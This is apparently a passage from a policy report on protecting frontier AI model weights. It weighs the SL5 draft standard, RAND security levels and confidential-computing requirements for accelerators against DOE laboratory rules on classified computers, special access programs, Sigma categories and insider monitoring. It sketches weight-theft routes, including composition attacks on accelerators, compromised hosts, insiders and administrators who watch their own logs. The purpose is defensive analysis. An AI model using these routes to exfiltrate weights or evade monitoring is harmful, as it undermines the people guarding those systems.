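The draft's hardest technical demands concern accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. A server's main processor, the host, normally controls its accelerators. The draft assumes that an attacker may control the host, so the accelerators must protect the weights on their own.

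Data would arrive encrypted. The accelerator would then, in a fixed order, block the host from the relevant part of its memory, decrypt the data, compute, and encrypt the result before letting the host back in. The chip also needs a built-in identity that others can verify, encrypted connections to neighboring chips, and resistance to physical tampering wherever data is unencrypted. It must run only signed code.

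Commercial chips fall short of this in three ways, according to Thiergart and colleagues:

- On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area in the server's main processor. An attacker who defeats that processor could undermine the accelerator.
- Manufacturers' security claims still exclude physical attacks, the gap that RAND noted in 2024.
- Nothing prevents what the draft calls composition attacks, in which an attacker combines approved operations to leak data. For example, one approved operation might copy a block of memory and another might attach a block of memory to an outgoing answer. Each is harmless in normal use, but someone who controls the order in which they run could use the pair to extract weights.

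The draft points to two possible remedies for composition attacks. Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, has the chip's firmware check that operations run in an approved order, without relying on the main processor. A company could instead merge many small operations into a few larger programs and verify that none of them leaks data, alone or together. This doesn't require the chip maker's help, but it is more work for the company. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether either remedy is practical for ordinary training and research.

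Chip makers must build in most of the other features before a design goes to the factory. The draft warns that such features take years to develop, so requests made after a chip goes on sale come too late. To meet the target of 2028 or 2029, the relevant chips must already be in design or close to it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, argues for dedicated hardware to protect weights, partly on the grounds that the shielded areas in current processors would not be enough for highly sensitive national security settings. DOE has no obvious advantage in obtaining these features, because a laboratory that buys commercial accelerators gets the same chips as everyone else. Its guards and locked rooms may make the physical attacks harder, though.

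### A proposal for a national sprint

The draft lets companies decide whether to build any of this. Sella Nevo, who also led RAND's 2024 study, argued in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that they would not do so on their own, for two reasons. The first is that a company suffers only part of the harm from a breach. If a foreign state plants a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, for example, the company's peacetime profits are unaffected. The second is that a company that spends heavily on security while its rivals do not will fall behind. AI Lab Watch, a blog that follows the companies' safety practices, argues in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that real assurance would take level 5, but that even a company that cares about safety should not adopt it alone.

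Nevo therefore wanted the White House to coordinate a two-to-three-year effort across the Defense, Commerce and Energy departments, the NSA and other agencies. The NSA would help companies audit their software, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would develop ways to rewrite insecure code and prove programs correct. The government would share some of its technology for making hardware tamper-resistant, which it has been reluctant to release. It would also map the supply chain for AI chips and consider a reserve of critical components, modeled on the national oil reserve. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with the methods of a hostile state, including undisclosed software flaws and break-ins.

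DOE's largest role would be in developing the data centers. Nevo proposed that it help study whether a level 5 data center is feasible and whether existing government or commercial sites could be converted. DOE or the Defense Department would then run small pilot sites that could operate finished models but not train them from scratch. These sites would test the security measures, handle sensitive government work and provide an emergency location for any model found after training to need protection. Full-scale centers would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and partner with private organizations to operate them, as it does at the national laboratories.

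According to Nevo, no existing facility or security plan could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a leading state's top-priority operations. This leaves open whether an existing classified site could defend a model that only a limited number of cleared people use, which is much closer to what DOE does now.

Nevo also argued that preparing for level 5 would not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody would have to use the new tools until they were needed. His argument is more convincing for software and chip designs than for data centers, which cost billions even if nobody runs them at level 5.

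Some of the piloting has begun outside government. MATS, a research training program where Thiergart is a mentor, reports that her team is building mock level 5 data centers in coordination with leading AI companies and still aims for 2028. However, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* concludes that, on the current path, companies will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches level 5.

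### Where the companies stand

The companies' published commitments are well below the draft's target. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection between levels 2 and 4, according to AI Lab Watch. It reserves level 4 for models that do AI research with almost no people involved, the stage for which the draft specifies level 5. Anthropic uses its own scale and says its weights are highly protected against theft by most attackers. In 2025 Nevo found that OpenAI had not committed to specific security measures, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

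The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have since expanded their safety frameworks, but that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who decides. Without an independent audit, outsiders cannot tell whether a company has kept its security promises.

Estimates of actual security are mostly informal. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart guessed that most leading companies were finishing level 2 and moving into level 3, with a few perhaps starting on level 4 and some well behind. She based this on her own contact with the companies, none of which had published a level. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, put the leading companies at roughly level 3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review published in February,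 found that security varied across the industry. It also found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, presumably not counting leaks like those of the Meta and Mistral models. This is only mildly reassuring, because RAND's experts say few state attacks become public.

Two incidents in 2026 give some idea of what less capable attackers can do. In April, unauthorized users reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through an outside contractor's access on the day Anthropic began a limited release, according to Attack Surface AI. In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). Using a model without permission is not the same as copying its weights, and a break-in at one part of a company does not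 mean the weights were within reach. Still, a handful of people is far fewer than the hundred that RAND assumes for a routine state operation.

The most specific assessment came in early December 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the story. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below level 3. Brianna Rosen, who once worked for the National Security Council and has examined both companies' security, said on the record that neither was fully at level 3. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and the government should require it. Reuters could not independently verify the report.

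Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is fair criticism of the exact rating, since an outsider cannot test whether an output-rate limit or a restricted interface works. It does less to weaken the broader finding, because Anthropic had already conceded much of it. Faisal writes that in an August 2026 risk report, the company said that neither its own security nor any other leading developer's was good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4. It also excluded state attackers who use new chains of software flaws, and sophisticated insiders, from the scope of its current safeguards. RAND's level 3 is supposed to stop insiders as well as crime syndicates, so excluding sophisticated insiders could by itself keep the company below level 3, depending on what Anthropic means by "sophisticated."

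## What protects a classified computer at a DOE laboratory?

The government sets the security rules for a DOE laboratory's classified computers, and a federal official has to approve each computer before it runs. AI companies, by contrast, write their own security rules and mostly judge for themselves whether they have followed them.

The central rule is DOE Order 205.1D, the cybersecurity order from April 2024. It appears to have remained in force after the August 2026 overhaul, since Fermilab's contract still lists it after adding more than two dozen new or revised orders on August 18. Order 205.1D relies on Order 470.4 for handling and reporting incidents that involve classified information and on Order 471.6 for protecting Restricted Data, but DOE has since replaced both with Order 470.7. Order 470.6, which covers spying by technical means, is still in force.

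### Requirements for the computer itself

The cybersecurity order's attachment on national security systems is only three pages long because it mostly passes on requirements from elsewhere. The main source is the Committee on National Security Systems (CNSS), the government-wide body that writes rules for these computers. Under one of its instructions, CNSSI 1253, officials separately rate the harm that would follow if information leaked, if someone altered it, and if the system stopped working, each as Low, Moderate or High. Each rating has a baseline, a list of controls from the NIST catalog that the SL5 Task Force also used for its draft.

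The 2024 order does not print the rating that goes with each kind of secret. An older version, which the Department of Energy (2011) issued and amended several times, rated the harm from a leak this way:

| Information on the system | Harm if it leaked |
|---|---|
| Confidential, not weapons-related | Low |
| Confidential Restricted Data | Moderate |
| Secret, not weapons-related | Moderate |
| Secret Restricted Data | Moderate to High |
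| Secret Restricted Data in the category Sigma 14 | High |
| Top Secret, not weapons-related | High |

Under that version, officials started Secret Restricted Data at the top of its range and could reduce the controls after assessing the risk.

These ratings measure how bad a leak would be, while RAND's levels measure how strong an attacker the system can withstand, so a High rating does not correspond to any particular RAND level. Because the scale stops at High, an ordinary Top Secret report and a file that a rival state would spend a billion dollars to get can have the same rating. A site that wants more protection for the file has to add it.

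Some requirements in the attachment are firm. The Department of Energy requires encryption of data in storage and in transit on national security systems, as well as multifactor login, where users prove their identity in two ways, such as with a PIN and a smart card. Only the head of the agency can authorize an exception, through a process set out in a presidential memorandum. The NSA must approve the encryption methods, and no official may authorize a new system without them. The attachment doesn't mention data that a processor is working on, which is the gap that confidential computing is meant to close.

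The attachment also gives a role to the director of the NSA, who serves as National Manager for national security systems. A laboratory must report any known or suspected compromise to the National Manager through its DOE office and follow any emergency directive issued in response. The National Manager can also ask for reports on the condition of all DOE's national security systems. This allows the NSA, which has its own knowledge of foreign hacking, to step in when a laboratory has a problem.

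The attachment does not require a classified system to be isolated. It requires the inventory of cross-domain solutions and asks DOE's offices to plan for cloud technology and for "zero trust," a network design in which no user or device is trusted automatically for being inside the network. Zero trust helps against an intruder who is already inside, but it addresses a different problem from the isolation that RAND's level 5 calls for.

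The rest of the order applies to DOE computers in general. It requires laboratories to give every user and program the fewest privileges that will do the job, install intrusion-detection software on each machine, record important events, and test their incident response plans every year. Staff must review an independent auditor's report on a supplier's controls before signing up for its service. Contracts for parts of national security systems must include security specifications and warranties. These are real checks on suppliers, but an auditor's report on a company's procedures will rarely reveal a flaw planted in a chip.

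Removable media are especially important for a computer with no outside connections, because they are how data gets in. The order's public text sets only loose rules for them. It requires sites to use such media securely, and under its rules for government-issued devices, sites are to "encourage" settings that reduce the risk from removable drives. It leaves the rest to local plans. The order's references include a separate CNSS policy on removable media for national security systems, which presumably goes further.

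When a body such as CNSS changes a requirement, the order requires the change to go through the responsible DOE office and the contracting process before the contractor must comply. This spares contractors sudden and possibly expensive obligations, but it also means that a laboratory may not yet have to adopt a defense against a newly discovered attack that CNSS already requires.

NNSA's baseline adds further requirements at the weapons laboratories, and little of it is public. The summary of NNSA's *SD 205.1, Baseline Cybersecurity Program* (2017) describes an agency-wide approach to risk that incorporates NIST, CNSS and DOE requirements, but it lists no controls. NNSA drafted a replacement after the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research group, reviewed the agency's compliance with federal requirements. According to a 2022 ExchangeMonitor article, *NNSA Plans to Finalize New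 Cybersecurity Directive in April, Agency Tells GAO*, the agency expected to issue it by the following April. The version in the Los Alamos contract is dated two years after that.

### Vaults, guards and stray signals

A spy who can walk up to a computer does not need to hack it over a network. Under Order 470.7, the Department of Energy requires each site to write its own plans for locks and keys, barriers, secure storage, vault construction, entry and exit searches, and the list of banned items. A designated federal security official approves the plans. Government-wide regulations on storing classified material still apply, so sites cannot choose weak locks.

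Rooms for SCI and for special access programs (programs with extra safeguards and lists of approved people) are exceptions to this local approach and must follow the federal policies written for them. For SCI, those policies include the intelligence agencies' standard from which Thiergart and colleagues adapted their Red Zone. Such rooms therefore have walls and doors that meet a known standard, while the vault around an ordinary Secret system may differ from one laboratory to the next.

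Some laboratories will stay under the old orders until their contracts change, but those orders are hard for the public to get. The Department of Energy now posts only current orders in its *Directives Library*, and anyone outside DOE must request a cancelled one, even if it still binds a laboratory.

The contractor manages the guards. Order 470.7 requires them to show that they are fit enough for their site and position, including in strength, endurance, agility and mobility. A federal official and government lawyers must approve each site's rules on when guards may use deadly force. The order leaves each site to determine its own response times, whereas the SL5 draft standard sets fixed limits. Guards at a weapons laboratory may well respond faster than the draft requires, but no public rule requires them to.

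Sites also plan against different attackers. NNSA's laboratories start from the design basis threat, DOE's baseline document for analyzing who might attack a site. Other parts of DOE make their own estimates of the adversary's numbers, skills, equipment and tactics, and set their own thresholds for acceptable risk. The August order emphasizes the most dangerous quantities of nuclear material and treats classified matter as one of several other kinds of asset to protect. A computer at a site that holds plutonium probably benefits from fences and guards meant for the plutonium, so a classified computer at a laboratory without such material may have less physical protection.

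Some of the signals that equipment leaks pass through walls, and order 470.6 deals with spying by such technical means. According to the Department of Energy, its elements include TEMPEST protection against these leaks, searches for hidden bugs, and protected cabling for unencrypted classified lines that pass through less secure areas. The order also covers wireless devices.

The measures apply to people as well as equipment. The Department of Energy's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures* (2024), which implements order 470.6 at headquarters, covers employees, visitors and tenants in any area where people discuss, process, view or store classified information.

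The 2011 cybersecurity order required a certified TEMPEST specialist to evaluate a computer system before its first approval and again after any significant change. The 2024 version does not spell this out. The detailed rules may now be in documents that are not public. The Department of Energy's public summary, *DOE O 470.6, Technical Security Program*, says that three of the order's attachments are for official use only and that the order has a classified annex.

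NNSA restricts its own version in the same way. The public summary of NNSA's *SD 470.6, Technical Security Program (OUO)* describes its purpose as protection against "the most advanced technical adversaries," which sounds like the attackers in RAND's top class. The summary gives only this intent, without specifying how much shielding a room has or how often anyone checks it.

Contractors who break the rules can lose money. Under the Atomic Energy Act, DOE can impose civil penalties for violating its requirements for protecting classified information, and a federal regulation, 10 CFR 824, sets the procedure. Because an approved site security plan has the force of an order, violating the plan can also lead to a penalty. The 2011 cybersecurity order also listed contractual punishments, such as cutting a contractor's fee or refusing to reimburse a cost.

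These penalties give the companies that run the laboratories a reason to follow the rules, and AI companies' voluntary commitments have no obvious equivalent. But the penalties apply only to violations, and a laboratory can lose secrets without breaking any rule. If a contractor followed its approved security plan and a foreign intelligence service still stole secrets, the contractor would presumably owe nothing.

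### One computer's path to approval

DOE follows NIST's Risk Management Framework, which covers a system from its first description to its retirement. The framework would apply, for example, if a weapons laboratory bought a cluster of AI chips so that weapon designers could ask a language model questions about Secret Restricted Data.

Officials first rate the harm that a leak, tampering or a breakdown of the cluster would cause, and these ratings determine the baselines. Under the 2011 table, a leak of the weapon data would rate Moderate or High, with High as the starting point. Officials might also rate tampering as High, because an altered model could give a designer wrong answers that are hard to notice. A breakdown would matter less if the designers could wait a few days for repairs.

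The laboratory then selects controls, starting from the baselines and adding or dropping some to suit the machine. The cluster can inherit the site's guards, badge readers and login system, which officials have already reviewed, so its owner can concentrate on what is particular to the cluster. However, a weakness in a shared login system affects every computer that inherits it. RAND's requirement for independent layers is meant to prevent this.

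Next the laboratory writes a system security plan that describes the cluster, its connections, its users and each control. The contractor also appoints a security officer for the system and prepares for breakdowns and intrusions. Assessors then compare the computer with the documents, because the two may not yet match.

If the assessors find that some servers run outdated firmware, the basic software built into hardware, and that the cluster's logs miss certain file transfers, the laboratory does not necessarily have to stop using the cluster. The Department of Energy (DOE) allows three responses to a vulnerability. Staff can fix or reduce it by the deadline in their office's cybersecurity plan. They can enter it in a plan of action and milestones, which tracks known weaknesses and their repair. Or DOE can accept the risk in a letter. Problems that will take 30 days or more to fix, or that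 need significant resources, also go into a DOE-wide repository, where people outside the laboratory can follow them.

The authorizing official then decides whether to approve the cluster. The official must be a federal employee, so the contractor that built the cluster cannot approve it, and must complete DOE's training within 60 days of taking the job and again each year. After weighing the assessment, the unfinished repairs and the value of the work, the official can let the cluster run without restrictions or set conditions, such as limiting it to a few users until the logging works. Under the order, the laboratory should get enough time to meet the conditions, but there is no maximum. Once the laboratory has met them, it gets an unrestricted approval for the rest of the original term.

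Some risk always remains, and the order requires a record of who accepted it. The authorizing official must document the level of risk and inform the appropriate officials. A responsible program authority must separately accept, in writing, any risks from bugs, emissions and unprotected cables that the laboratory has not dealt with. Order 470.7 takes the same approach to physical security and makes accepting risk a federal duty that nobody may delegate.

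If the cluster cannot meet a requirement, the laboratory can ask for a waiver. How hard that is depends on who wrote the requirement. The authorizing official can decide locally to grant an exception to DOE's own controls, and the responsible office keeps a record of it. Requests to waive CNSS requirements must go through the committee's own process. Waiving multifactor login or encryption requires approval from the head of the agency, so the most basic protections are the hardest to waive.

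The rules for waiving physical security requirements have also changed. The Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Planning*, part of the older rules, required a site seeking an exemption to analyze the risk, describe any compensating measures, and state how long the exemption would last. Order 470.7 does not repeat that list, and requests go through DOE's general process for directives. The order requires a risk analysis and legal consultation when a site wants to depart from a federal regulation that has no exemption process of its own.

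If the designers also wanted the model to read intelligence reports that contain SCI, the authorizing official would instead be the director of DOE's intelligence office. The director can delegate this authority but remains responsible for how others use it. Two clusters in the same building could therefore run the same model under different officials and different rules.

After approval, the laboratory has to keep monitoring the cluster, and the authorizing official decides whether a change is significant enough to require a new approval. The order does not discuss AI models, so it is unclear whether swapping in a newer and much more capable model would count as significant. Such a swap can make the cluster a far more attractive target for theft without changing its hardware or controls.

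If an approval runs out before the next one is ready, the laboratory can ask for an extension of up to a year for any of seven reasons listed in the order. Some are sensible, such as shutting the system down soon or moving to a cloud service that already has approval. Another is that contract problems have delayed the security assessment. In that case the cluster could run for up to a year after a new decision on its safety was due, although the laboratory must keep its security plan and list of repairs up to date.

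### What an approval proves

A DOE approval records a named federal employee's judgment that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is more than most AI companies can show to outsiders. RAND's tests provide a different kind of evidence. A system fails them if any one layer fails, whereas DOE can list a failed layer for repair and keep the system running. Both approaches are reasonable, but only RAND's supports a claim about which attackers a system would stop.

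Cost is meant to be part of the decision. The cybersecurity order calls for the flexibility to tailor protections "to cost-effectively reduce information security risks to an acceptable level." The head of each DOE office or program sets its risk tolerance and appoints its authorizing officials, who answer to that head. An official whose program is behind schedule might feel pressure to approve a system that still needs many repairs. DOE's chief information officer provides some protection against this by setting the standards for these appointments and cancelling any that violate them.

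The order likewise requires "frequent" exercises in which a red team attacks and a blue team defends, with the results going to the authorizing official, but each office decides which systems need these exercises and how often. It also requires penetration testing, a more limited search for ways in, on "applicable" systems. DOE has a program for accepting reports of flaws from the public, but it excludes national security systems.

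If a red team attacks a system every two years, a flaw that appears at a random moment between tests will go untested for a year on average. RAND assumes that a routine operation by a leading state takes about that long. The published order allows laboratories to test their most important classified systems every few months but does not require it, so some may test that often and others may not.

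A good argument for leaving so much to local judgment is that a uniform checklist makes a laboratory spend money on controls that do little for a particular machine. Phishing drills and encrypted web addresses, which matter a great deal on an office network, hardly matter on an isolated cluster. The 2011 order already rejected what it called a "controls compliance" approach and stated that managing security risk is not an exact science. For order 470.7, DOE argues that matching guards and money to the consequences of a loss gives better protection than identical rules everywhere. Berkeley Lab describes the wider overhaul as applying requirements "in a smarter, more effective way," without weakening DOE's commitment to security.

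RAND's method partly supports this argument, since it starts from the attacker and lets an organization reach the same goal by other means. Tailoring can also add protection, because a site that learns of a new kind of attack can respond without waiting for headquarters to rewrite an order.

The weakness is the estimate of the threat. A laboratory can calculate how much money and time a control takes, but it has to guess the chance that a foreign service will use the route the control blocks. Few state attacks become public, so a guess based on public cases will usually be too low. DOE is better placed than a company to make this estimate, because its intelligence office helps manage the department's assessment of cyber threats, with contributions from specialists in bugging and emissions. Authorizing officials may therefore know of attacks that no AI company has heard of.

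Even with good intelligence, "acceptable" and "cost-effective" are awkward goals for defending against a state's top-priority operation. RAND's level 5 list is long and expensive because each measure counters something that only the strongest attackers would try. An official who weighs those measures one at a time could sensibly reject many of them. Tailoring would probably work well for most classified systems, but it could leave the few that a rival state wants most underprotected, unless someone decides in advance that cost will not be the deciding factor for those systems.

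Independent inspection can correct some of this, because an inspector who doesn't depend on a program's success has less reason to excuse its weaknesses. DOE's Office of Enterprise Assessments oversees the cybersecurity program separately from the offices that approve systems, and its findings go into the DOE-wide repository of problems that laboratories have to fix. The order does not specify how often the office must examine any given classified computer. DOE has a separate order on independent oversight, and a revised version entered Fermilab's contract in August 2026. Inspectors see a system only from time to time, so the daily monitoring still matters.

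In 2022, auditors found that this monitoring was incomplete. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked NNSA and its contractors against six basic practices for managing cyber risk, such as assigning responsibility for it. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog report identifies cybersecurity failings at National Nuclear Security Administration*, they had fully put four of the six in place for traditional computing, a category that includes the machines used to design weapons. Continuous monitoring was one of the two they had not. GAO also found that contractors oversaw their subcontractors' cybersecurity inconsistently.

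The finding matters for approvals because an official who accepts a risk in January relies on someone noticing if it grows by June. Without full monitoring, the approval describes the system as it was on the day of the decision. The audit covers practices across an agency and doesn't show that any classified computer was open to attack. It is also four years old. One of GAO's nine recommendations was that NNSA fully carry out a strategy for continuous monitoring, and NNSA may have acted on it since.

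More recent evidence covers only unclassified systems. DOE's inspector general reviewed 29 locations between January 2024 and May 2025, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Inspector General says NNSA fixed some weaknesses in unclassified cyber program* (2025). Sites had closed 19 of 63 recommendations from 2024, leaving 44, or about 70 percent, open. Classified systems have stricter rules and probably get more attention, so this figure may not apply to them. But it shows that a weakness can stay on a DOE repair list for a long time, and authorizing officials rely on such lists when they let a computer run with known flaws.

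## What do special access programs and controls on staff add?

A federal official's approval of a computer does not cover the people who use and maintain it. Thousands of employees at a weapons laboratory may hold the same clearance, so DOE also has rules that limit access to the few who need a particular secret, and rules for monitoring those people afterwards. It developed most of these rules to protect secrets that people could learn and repeat. Someone would have to copy files to steal model weights, so some of the rules help much more than others.

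### Special access programs

DOE's *Special Access Programs* (2022), a chapter of its headquarters security plan, defines a special access program as one that protects a specific class of classified information with safeguards and access limits beyond those normal for its classification level. DOE offices may not set up informal substitutes, such as their own "limited access" or "controlled access" programs.

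Section 4.3 of the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) is the legal basis for special access programs. Unless the president decides otherwise, only the secretaries of energy, defense, state and homeland security, the attorney general, the director of national intelligence, and their principal deputies can create one. Unless a statute requires the program, the official must find that the information faces an exceptional threat or is exceptionally vulnerable, and that the normal access rules for its classification level would not protect it. The official must also keep the number of people with access reasonably small and review the program every year.

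A laboratory director who wanted a special access program for model weights would therefore have to persuade the secretary of energy or the deputy secretary. The finding would not be hard to justify for a leading model, since the most capable attackers in RAND's classification might spend $1 billion on a single theft. But the order applies only to classified information, so the weights would have to be classified first.

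A clearance makes someone eligible for a special access program, but an official still has to approve that person by name. The person then learns the program's rules and signs an agreement to keep its secrets, a step called a read-in. The Defense Department's instruction for its own programs (DoD, 2013) limits access to the minimum number of people needed to carry out the program.

A special access program's computers also need separate approval. At the Defense Department, officials appointed for these programs authorize the computers, using a guide that adds controls to the baselines for ordinary classified systems. Less is public about DOE's arrangements. DOE (2007) marked its manual on these programs for official use only and kept it off the public directives site, and Order 471.5 replaced it in 2011.

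Some special access programs are acknowledged, meaning the government admits they exist but keeps the details classified. Others are unacknowledged, and only people with access are supposed to know about them, so outsiders cannot count DOE's programs. This secrecy makes spying harder because a foreign service cannot recruit staff from a project it doesn't know exists. It would protect a commercial model less, because everyone knows the model exists and its maker keeps copies elsewhere, but it could hide where the government keeps its copy and who looks after it.

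The law that governs NNSA requires its administrator to report on special access programs to the congressional defense committees every year and to notify them 30 days before starting a new one. The administrator may leave out details whose disclosure would harm national security, but must then give them to the committees' senior members. DOE also has an internal committee that oversees these programs for both the department and NNSA.

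### Sigma categories

The Sigma categories apply a lighter version of the same idea to nuclear weapon data. On top of a clearance, each person needs an authorization for the category. The Department of Energy has three active ones:

- Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that could let someone detonate a US nuclear weapon without permission or block its authorized use.
- Sigma 15 covers the design of the systems that prevent unauthorized use.
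- Sigma 20 covers crude or improvised nuclear devices and ways to make them.

DOE's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026) sets the rules for Sigma 14 and 15, which include some of the country's most sensitive weapon data. A coordinator at each site approves the authorizations. An authorized person still cannot see everything in the category, because anyone who shares a document must check that the recipient needs that specific information. Staff must lock the documents away or keep them under the constant control of an authorized person, and an engineer with authorization may work with them alone.

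Until August 2026, DOE had a category, Sigma 18, for information more like model weights. DOE created it in 2011 for complete weapon designs, and it came to include weapon design codes, the software that simulates a nuclear explosion. Like model weights, a design code is a file that gives its holder a capability. DOE abolished Sigma 18 in its August order. The codes presumably remain classified, and a laboratory may keep its own list of people who can use them, but DOE no longer requires a Sigma authorization for the files that most resemble weights.

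DOE requires controls on computers equivalent to those for paper documents and leaves the details to site security plans. A network may hold weapon data only if each user's access is limited to what their clearance, Sigma authorizations and work allow. A language model makes this difficult. If it can read both Sigma 14 and Sigma 15 documents, it may draw on both to answer someone authorized for only one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn of the same problem at AI companies, where a coding assistant with broad access might reveal restricted work to the wrong employee. A laboratory could run a separate copy of the model for each group of users, with only the documents that group may read, but it would have more copies of the weights to guard.

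### Vetting and monitoring staff

Access lists determine who gets in. DOE relies on other measures to judge whether those people are trustworthy and to notice if that changes.

| Control | Whom it covers | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearance investigation and continuous vetting | Everyone with a Q or L clearance | Debts, arrests, foreign ties, false statements | A recruit with a clean record |
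| Human Reliability Program | Designated posts, mostly around nuclear weapons and material | Illness, drug or alcohol abuse, worrying behavior | A healthy, sober spy |
| Counterintelligence polygraph | Some staff in intelligence, special access programs or regular Top Secret work | Physical reactions to questions about spying or sabotage | A spy who stays calm |
| Insider threat program | All federal and contractor employees, with monitoring of classified systems | Unusual copying, policy violations, reported concerns | Theft that looks like normal work |
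| Two-person rule | Designated tasks, especially work on nuclear explosives | An unauthorized act by one person | Two people acting together |

Before DOE grants a Q clearance, investigators check the applicant's records and interview people who know them. Officials then judge the results under a federal regulation, 10 CFR 710. Investigators used to repeat this process every several years. Continuous vetting adds automated checks of criminal, financial and other records, so officials can learn of an arrest or a large new debt soon after it happens. Cleared staff must also report matters such as foreign travel and contacts. When they sign DOE's *Security Acknowledgement* (2025), they accept that willful or grossly careless disclosure can cost them access to buildings, computers and classified programs. These checks work best against problems that leave a record, so they may miss a careful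 insider recruited by a foreign state.

The Human Reliability Program, under 10 CFR 712, covers people who work with nuclear explosives or large quantities of weapons-usable material, including some who guard or transport them. Each year a supervisor, medical staff, a manager and a security official review each participant, who also takes random drug and alcohol tests. The program is DOE's nearest counterpart to the military screening program that RAND uses as a model at level 4.

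The regulation also lets DOE add other posts that could seriously affect national security, which might include the custodians of model weights. But DOE requires contractors to enroll only the fewest people needed for effective operations and to review the list periodically. A laboratory could probably justify enrolling a few custodians more easily than a whole team of system administrators.

Under 10 CFR 709, people in certain sensitive jobs undergo a counterintelligence evaluation, which can include a polygraph. Examiners ask about espionage, sabotage, terrorism, unauthorized disclosure, secret foreign contacts and deliberate misuse of government information systems. The last two topics would apply well to someone stealing model weights, but the polygraph is a weak test. In a 2003 review requested by DOE, the National Research Council gave a hypothetical example of 10,000 employees, 10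 of them spies. A test set to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people. At that rate, a program with 51 people and no spies would produce about eight false alarms. The polygraph may deter some people and give investigators leads, but passing it is poor evidence of loyalty.

The insider threat program is the best suited to protecting model weights because it also covers what people do on a computer. DOE's *Insider Threat Program* (2024) requires monitoring user activity on all national security systems. At a minimum, the monitoring tools must record keystrokes, capture screens, and log the full content of emails and of data going in or out. They must also track files that users rename or move, and raise alerts.

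A central office, the Analysis and Referral Center, monitors classified systems that are linked to DOE's wider networks. On other systems, it approves the monitoring tool, but the site does the monitoring and reports any concerns. A local group of specialists in counterintelligence, cybersecurity, personnel security and physical security then investigates, and it updates the center every 30 days on cases the center refers. Counterintelligence staff get the first chance to decide whether a foreign service is involved.

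An isolated computer, the kind RAND recommends for weights, therefore gets less direct central oversight. On a small system, the administrators might also maintain the tool meant to detect their own misconduct. DOE requires sites to restrict who handles the monitoring data, but the order does not bar a system's own administrators from handling it. A laboratory could fix this by giving the monitoring work to other staff and sending the logs to a machine that the administrators cannot change.

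DOE has also struggled to get its insider threat program working. According to HSToday, the Director of National Intelligence told the Secretary of Energy in March 2022 that the official in charge lacked support across the department. Another review team found senior leaders unreceptive to breaking down "cultural stovepipes" in the program. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Offers Recommendations to Help DOE Advance Insider Threat Program Implementation* reports that GAO then urged DOE to track its responses to such findings and assess the program's needs for staff, technology and money. The December 2024 order gives that assessment to a committee of senior officials, and in September 2025 DOE moved the program to its intelligence office. It is not publicly known whether these changes solved the problem.

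A two-person rule prevents anyone from acting alone, or at least makes the act visible, so it does not depend on judging anyone's character. DOE uses one for work on nuclear explosives, but its order on Sigma 14 and 15 data does not require one. Because RAND and the SL5 draft standard both call for more than one person to approve any copying of weights, a laboratory would have to add this rule to its own security plan.

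### An example with 51 people

Suppose a laboratory puts a model in a special access program so that weapon designers can ask it about Secret Restricted Data. Forty designers need its answers, eight people maintain the machine, and three can access the weight files. All 51 need a Q clearance and a place on the program's access list, and the monitoring covers all of them.

| Group | Rules specific to the group | What the laboratory would have to add |
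|---|---|---|
| 40 users | Sigma authorization, if the model can read Sigma data | An interface that returns only answers |
| 8 maintainers | Extra controls on administrator accounts | Encryption that keeps the weights from them, and monitoring by other staff |
| 3 custodians | Human Reliability Program, if DOE designates their posts | A separate list for the weight files and a two-person rule |

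DOE's published rules treat the three groups almost alike. The program's list determines who may know its secrets, and all 51 people qualify. The list does not distinguish between reading the model's answers and copying its weights. The laboratory could write a second list of people who may copy the weights. With three names, it would be well under RAND's level 3 limit of 20.

But 11 people may be able to reach the weights, because an administrator who controls a computer's operating system can normally read its files and memory, even without being on the access list. The number falls to three only if the weights stay encrypted and the maintainers cannot obtain the keys or reach the weights while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to provide this protection, but commercial AI chips do not yet meet the SL5 draft's requirements.

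As a rough calculation, suppose each person independently has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign service at some point during the program. The chance of at least one spy is about 40 percent among 51 people, 10 percent among 11 and 3 percent among three. If two of the three custodians must approve any copy, the foreign service needs to recruit two of them, and the chance falls to about 0.03 percent. The true risk for the custodians would be higher, because a foreign service would concentrate on them. Even so, reducing the number of people who can copy the weights and requiring two of them to act together probably helps more than vetting all 51 again.

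### Secrets in people's heads and files on a disk

Weapon knowledge and model weights need different defenses, and RAND's work on algorithmic insights explains why. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop in May 2025 and gathered the views of 20 experts. They found 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI models, six of which were not on the earlier list for weights. These include hiring or questioning former employees, drawing out information in conversation, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered human spying the most serious threat.

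An insight is harder to protect if it is short, if many employees need it, if it exists in many places, or if outsiders can infer it from a product's behavior. The most valuable ideas are often easy to pass on. For example, the transformer, the design behind most current language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartments their main defense, reducing how many people and devices hold an insight, and especially how many people know all of it.

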